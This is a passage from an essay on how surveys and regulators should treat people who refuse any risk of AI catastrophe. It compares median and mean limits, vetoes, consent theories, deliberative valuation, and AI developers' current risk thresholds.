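Governments need critics who will help write the rules for AI, but a critic who thinks the whole technology is wrong may see no point in discussing which safeguards it should have.

Others reply that an absolute objection to AI is perfectly reasonable. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that such an objection could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralizing works.

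The answer seems to depend on what the person objects to. Someone may think that companionship is worth having only between beings who can care about each other. More evidence that AI companions make people less lonely does not answer that objection, and Raz would say that refusing the substitute is part of understanding friendship. An artist may object that companies trained an image generator on her work without permission. Other people's enjoyment of the images does not answer her objection, just as the pleasure of driving a stolen car does not answer its owner's. It is harder to see what could make legal AI wrong in itself. If a program gave poor people better legal advice than they get now and made fewer mistakes, most reasons for opposing it would be gone.

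A person who ignores benefits in this way can still respond to facts. The artist should drop her objection if she learns that the company asked for permission and paid. Inzlicht's complaint is fair to make about people who would object whatever they learned, but a survey question about benefits can't identify them, because the artist would also answer that no benefit would change her view. Researchers would have to ask respondents what, if anything, would change their view.

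The most defensible rule for refusing to risk catastrophe is probably that nobody may expose everyone to a risk of death without their consent. The rule doesn't depend on a prediction about how AI will turn out, but it needs some limit, because people impose tiny risks on strangers whenever they drive. If AI really would cure diseases, other people would also die because of one person's refusal. A defender of the rule can answer that letting people die of disease is different from gambling with their lives. This returns to the dispute about actions and omissions.

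### Extinction as one problem among several

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but they saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and thought it would have to be around 30 percent before prevention became the highest priority. If people thought extinction was infinitely bad, they should want to prevent it before anything else, however unlikely it was.

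These participants weigh extinction against other problems. They give it more attention as it becomes more likely, and above some probability they rank it first. Their ranking is not absurd if they count only people alive today. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or a little over 5 million a year on average until the end of the century, compared with the 60 million people who already die each year. At 30 percent, the figure is about 32 million a year. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born should set the threshold far lower.

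The 30 percent figure is the chance of extinction at which people would put preventing it ahead of fighting poverty, war and disease. It doesn't show that Americans tolerate a 30 percent risk of extinction, because a person can find a 5 percent chance appalling and still think that feeding children comes first.

Still, half of the respondents in the Australian survey would not accept a new 1 percent risk in exchange for enormous benefits, while the median American believes that a 5 percent risk already exists and would not make it the top priority. The samples and questions differ, so the surveys don't show that the same people hold both views. But the pattern resembles the North Carolina results for household products, where shoppers would pay a few cents to prevent an injury but most would accept no sum for an additional one. Preventing a risk uses up a budget that is also needed for other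 things, whereas a survey respondent gives up nothing by refusing a new risk.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues also tried to change people's minds by giving them reasons, but judgements about how important it is to prevent extinction hardly moved. These participants were ranking extinction among other problems rather than treating it as beyond comparison, and they were just as hard to persuade. Resistance to argument is therefore a poor sign that a person follows an absolute rule.

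### Asking people why

Noetel gives no reasons why some Australians turned down the 1 percent risk, and a debriefing question would help to sort these refusals. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), where the stakes were lower, people read a scenario in which generative AI does legal work, rated how far they would accept its risks, and explained their rating in their own words. They also rated the scenario's plausibility from 1 to 5. The average was 3.68, and only 51 people chose 1 or 2. A check like that matters even more in a survey about catastrophe, where respondents may well doubt that one technology would solve climate change and add 20 years to their lives.

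A printed list of reasons could be modeled on the New England eagle survey. After someone turned down the 1 percent risk, the interviewer could ask which reason on the list came closest to their own.

| Reason for turning down the risk | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| One percent is too high, but I would accept a smaller risk (with a space for the figure) | A finite limit below 1 percent |
| I don't believe that AI would bring these benefits | Her limit for real benefits is unknown |
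| I think the true risk would be higher than 1 percent | She turned down a larger risk than the one described |
| I don't want AI companies to make this decision | An objection to the institution |
| Nobody has the right to take this risk for other people | A rule about consent, which a vote might satisfy |
| No benefit could justify any chance of a catastrophe | A protected value |

Such a list would probably undercount people who refuse because of a moral rule. In the moralization surveys, those with the most moralized views typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. A respondent who thinks building such a machine is simply wrong may tick "the true risk would be higher" because that sounds more like an argument.

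An interviewer can test someone's stated reason for refusing by making a second offer that removes it. If she says that a 1 percent risk is too high, the interviewer can offer one in a billion. If she doubts the figure, the interviewer can ask her to imagine that scientists she trusts have confirmed it. If she still refuses, practical worries were not her only reason. If she accepts, she may have a limit on the risk she will take, or she may treat one in a billion as zero, and the interviewer needs to make a few offers in between to find out which.

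## How to count refusals when setting an acceptable level of risk

Even when an interviewer has found out why someone refused, a government that wants to use the answers has to decide how much weight to give the refusal. An economist who estimates what people would pay for safety can treat a refusal as a problem with the data. But a limit on the risk of catastrophe binds everyone, including people who think the limit should be zero. Someone who answers a question about that limit answers as a citizen, in Sagoff's sense, and an analyst who drops her answer denies her a say in setting it.

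### Five limits from one set of answers

Suppose 1,000 people state the highest chance of a catastrophe they would accept from a new technology in return for its benefits. Zero is the answer of 450 people, while 150 say 1 in a million, 200 say 1 in 10,000 and 200 say 1 in 100. The table gives the limit that each of five rules would produce. The last column shows how many deaths each limit would allow on average, assuming the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

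| Rule | Limit | Average deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a veto | 0 | 0 |
| Median of all answers | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Median without the zeros | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Mean of all answers | 0.20 percent | 16 million |
| Mean without the zeros | 0.37 percent | 29 million |

The highest limit is about 3,700 times the lowest one above zero, although the answers are the same throughout.

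The 200 people who said 1 in 100 account for 99 percent of the sum of all the answers, so they almost entirely determine the mean and therefore the limit. If all 450 refusers had said 1 in a million instead, the mean would still be 0.20 percent. If just one of the 200 had said 100 percent, it would have risen to 0.30 percent. Refusers can't lower the mean by as much, because nobody can answer less than zero.

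The mean suits payments, which add up to a total, but not acceptable risks, since everyone has to live under the same limit.

On a question about compensation, a single infinite bid makes the mean infinite. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so an infinite bid goes at the top of the list. If 450 of the 1,000 said that no sum would be enough, the median would still be finite. It would be high, because about 91 percent of the people who named a sum would have asked for that much or less. Once more than half the answers are infinite, the median is infinite too.

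### The case for the median

The statistician Francis Galton argued for the median in a 1907 *Nature* article, "One Vote, One Value". According to Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton was thinking of juries that set damages and councils that decide on grants, where each member should have equal authority but the group has to arrive at one sum. He chose the middle estimate because a majority would reject any other as too high or too low. The biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his complaint that the average gives power to "'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

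In the imagined survey, 600 people find a limit of 1 in 10,000 too high, and 550 find a limit of zero too low. At 1 in a million, 450 want a lower limit and 400 want a higher one, so neither side has a majority.

In a follow-up letter, Galton (1907) pointed out that removing one answer moves the median by half a place in the ranking. Removing 450 zeros moves it by 225 places, which here raises the limit a hundredfold. But if an analyst removed fewer than 200 zeros, the median would stay at 1 in a million. She therefore doesn't have to classify every refusal correctly if she can tell whether more or fewer than 200 are faulty.

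The median is easier to distort in the other direction. If 51 of the people who wanted to say 1 in a million had typed 0 because the box took only whole percentages, the median would be zero. A survey that offers too few small risks has the same weakness, so the 2025 Australian survey shows only that the median limit was around 1 percent or lower.

Galton's argument also assumes that people prefer limits closer to their own. Someone who thinks every risk of catastrophe is equally wrong has no reason to prefer 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Suppose all 450 refusers think this way and abstain when both of the limits on offer are above zero. Votes on pairs of limits would then go as follows:

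- 1 in a million beats zero by 550 votes to 450.
- 1 in 10,000 beats 1 in a million by 400 votes to 150.
- Zero beats 1 in 10,000 by 600 votes to 400, because people whose limit is 1 in a million would rather have no technology than a risk a hundred times larger.

Every limit loses to another one, so majority voting can't pick a limit. This cycle disappears if more than 250 of the refusers would vote for the smaller risk as the lesser evil. Baron and Leshner's experiment with engineered wheat suggests that many would, because people who declared that no harm was acceptable still approved the wheat much more often when the harm was less likely. A survey can test this by asking refusers which of two risks they would choose if they had to.

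### What dropping the zeros assumes

An analyst who drops the zeros assumes that the refusers' real limits are distributed like those of the other 550 people. This is the usual assumption about protest zeros in payment surveys, but it is harder to defend here, because the question allows zero as an answer and a person who gives it may mean it. Dropping the zeros removes the strictest 45 percent of the public from a decision that affects them as much as anyone else.

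Some people nevertheless answer zero for reasons other than the size of the risk. A woman who would accept a small risk from a public laboratory may say zero because she distrusts the company that would run the technology. If the government is setting a limit for all developers, her zero is lower than the risk she would accept, and the analyst should look for her real limit. If it is deciding whether to license that company, her zero is correct and should count.

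### Consent and the veto

One argument for giving everyone a veto is that a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes. If nine of ten patients on a ward agree to an experimental drug, the doctor still may not give it to the one who refused. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes a version of this idea in contract theories, which derive moral rules from an agreement among all members of society. If the agreement requires actual consent, anyone can veto an action that exposes them to risk.

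Almost everything people do exposes someone else to some risk. If one person's refusal could block a risk, one resident could stop all flights over her town, and another could stop the ambulances. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm considers two solutions and finds serious practical problems with both. The first is to say that a risk violates people's rights only above some threshold. Someone then has to choose the threshold, which is what the survey was supposed to help with. The second is to allow risks but require compensation. That can't work for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, or for a person like Dag who says no payment would be enough.

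The other version of the contract depends on what people would hypothetically agree to, so one person's actual refusal is no longer decisive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a middle position in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He gives everyone a right not to be exposed to risk, but the right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. Road traffic can pass this test because people who endanger one another by driving also benefit from the roads. A technology that endangers everyone and enriches only its owners would fail it.

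On Hansson's view, a person can't stop a technology by refusing it, but the government has to show that she herself would be better off, not just the average citizen. This is difficult to apply to people who don't want the benefits. If the government decides what counts as an advantage, it can override any refusal by pointing to longer lives or higher incomes, but if the refuser decides, she can stop the technology after all.

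A veto also harms the people who would have benefited, and they didn't consent to it either. Suppose a technology has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone and would prevent 100,000 deaths from disease every year. The risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, so within five weeks a ban would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

A limit of zero is only possible for the risk that a technology adds, which the government can eliminate by banning the technology. The government can't bring the total chance of catastrophe to zero, because pandemics, wars and asteroids would remain, and the banned technology might have made some of them less likely.

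### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists limits that regulators use in other industries, and none of them is zero. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

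Each limit applies to a stated period, and a survey question about catastrophe needs one too. A person who accepts a risk of 1 in a million per year accepts about 1 in 10,000 over a century.

Regulators disagree about large accidents almost as much as the people in the imagined survey do. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with ten deaths, and it becomes a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. Nobody designed that rule for human extinction, but extending it to eight billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. No developer could show that its technology was that safe, so in practice the rule would have the same effect as the refusers' limit of zero.

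Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people take in everyday life, copying other industries or weighing costs against benefits. None of these methods records refusals. For example, someone who thinks nobody should gamble with humanity's future may still drive to work, and a regulator who observes this learns only that they accept the risks of driving.

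A government could give refusals some weight, but not a veto, by setting two limits as Britain does. Between the British limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The upper limit could be the median without the zeros, and the lower limit the median of all answers. In the imagined survey, this would forbid risks above 1 in 10,000 and require developers to keep working to reduce any risk above 1 in a million. Refusers would still have to live with a risk they rejected, but developers would have to do more to reduce it because of their answers.

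### Discussion before answering

Some researchers let people discuss an issue in a group before they put a value on it, a method known as deliberative monetary valuation. *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice*, by the economist Clive Spash, explains that most people have no settled preferences about complex environmental problems and may understand them poorly, and that discussion might help with both.

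*Reducing protest responses by deliberative monetary valuation* (Szabó, 2011) compared the method with an ordinary contingent valuation survey about biodiversity. Protest answers fell from 29 percent in the survey to 13 percent in the discussion groups. More people offered money, but the amounts were no larger. Szabó recommends spending the whole first session on the good, without mentioning valuation.

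If discussion reduced the 450 refusals in the imagined survey by the same proportion, about 200 would remain. The median would still be 1 in a million unless more than 100 of the people who changed their minds chose a higher limit.

In an earlier Scottish study, *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*, MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002) tested how more time and a group setting affect people's answers. They invited 52 people to small groups that met for an hour, then again a week later. Members could question the moderator, talk to their families between meetings and keep a diary. At the end of each meeting, they privately wrote down how much extra tax their household would pay and sealed the answer in an envelope. Interviewers asked 251 other people the same questions at home.

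After the second meeting, the most that group members would definitely pay averaged £4.49 a year, compared with £15.29 for interviewees who had seen the same list of amounts. In the week between meetings, 37 percent of group members changed their amount, with about as many raising it as lowering it. MacMillan and colleagues think that hurried interviewees may protest, or agree to pay, just to end the conversation. One woman had answered while her friends were waiting for her. The study doesn't report a protest rate, and it can't separate the effect of discussion from that of extra time or secret answers.

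Groups can also push people into agreement. MacMillan and colleagues warn that members may not want to contradict the others or may follow a dominant person, although participants' comments suggested that this had not happened. The pressure is probably greater on refusers, because a group that has met to produce a number can't easily finish its task if someone won't give one.

A fall in refusals is weak evidence that the remaining answers are better. The text that Atkinson and colleagues used to talk people out of protest zeros did not show that those people's doubts were mistaken. Some refusals also persist after discussion. *The importance of deliberation in valuing ecosystem services in developing countries* (Kenter, Hyde and colleagues, 2011) reports that monetary valuation broke down in the Solomon Islands because people were unwilling to trade away key benefits of nature.

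Researchers could check for group pressure by asking people again by post a month later. If many go back to refusing once they are at home, the group probably wore them down.

### How a citizens' panel could record refusals

A panel that advises on a risk limit could borrow from citizens' juries, in which about a dozen people question witnesses for two or three days and then agree on a recommendation. According to MacMillan and colleagues, juries have not usually had to name sums of money, partly because members may want to judge a project by several criteria. A panel on catastrophic risk should likewise be free to refuse to give a number.

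Panel members could first write down their limits in private. They would then hear evidence about the risks and benefits, including testimony from someone who thinks the technology should not exist, and answer again in sealed envelopes. Anyone who still said zero would explain why and say what, if anything, would change their answer. The panel's report would print all the limits, the median with and without the refusals, and the refusers' reasons in their own words, much as courts publish dissenting opinions.

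Knowing why people refused would be useful even if the limit stayed the same. If 120 of the 450 refusers said they would accept a small risk under independent inspection, the government would know which change could persuade them. If they said that nobody may take such a risk without a vote, the government could hold one.

A panel is too small to measure how common refusals are. If 45 percent of the public would answer zero, about one in seven randomly chosen panels of 100 people would have a majority of refusers and produce a median of zero. Researchers should therefore use a large survey to estimate the proportions and the panel to learn people's reasons.

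### How AI developers set limits now

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies state numerical limits on the probability and severity of harm, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as skill at designing weapons, that triggers extra safety measures, and it is easier to test than a probability of disaster. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the numerical limits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies still mostly used capability thresholds as of February 2026.

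In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts who should decide (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The table gives their average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
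| Academic and research institutions should have input | 1.43 |
| AI companies should have input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should have input | 1.04 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |

The experts were less keen on input from "the public", even though the public would be most affected by a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Some worried that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave estimates of the risk to specialists, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because that decision depends on how people value lives and benefits.

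The experts were also neutral, on average, about a strict rule against releasing a system above a risk limit. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. A refuser's limit of zero risk would be hard to enforce for the same reason, unless the government banned the technology outright.

Existing proposals have mostly drawn on organized groups. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had input from a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop, with participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. Schuett and colleagues also held a consultation that anyone could join online, but only 45 people took part.

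Companies have done less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria. No company described a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, and nearly all scored 0 percent on seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind got 10 percent for mentioning relevant research and industry forums. The scores cover only published policies, so some companies may have consulted people without saying so.

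The policies also contain no figure to compare with a public limit, because none of them pairs a severity of harm with a probability. OpenAI's policy, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify an acceptable probability of such harm.

Many developers instead judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as competitors' models or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed as the baseline moves. If each of 100 releases adds a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe to the one before, every release meets the median limit in the imagined survey, but the last one carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000. A survey that asks people for their limit should therefore specify whether the limit applies to one model or to all models together.
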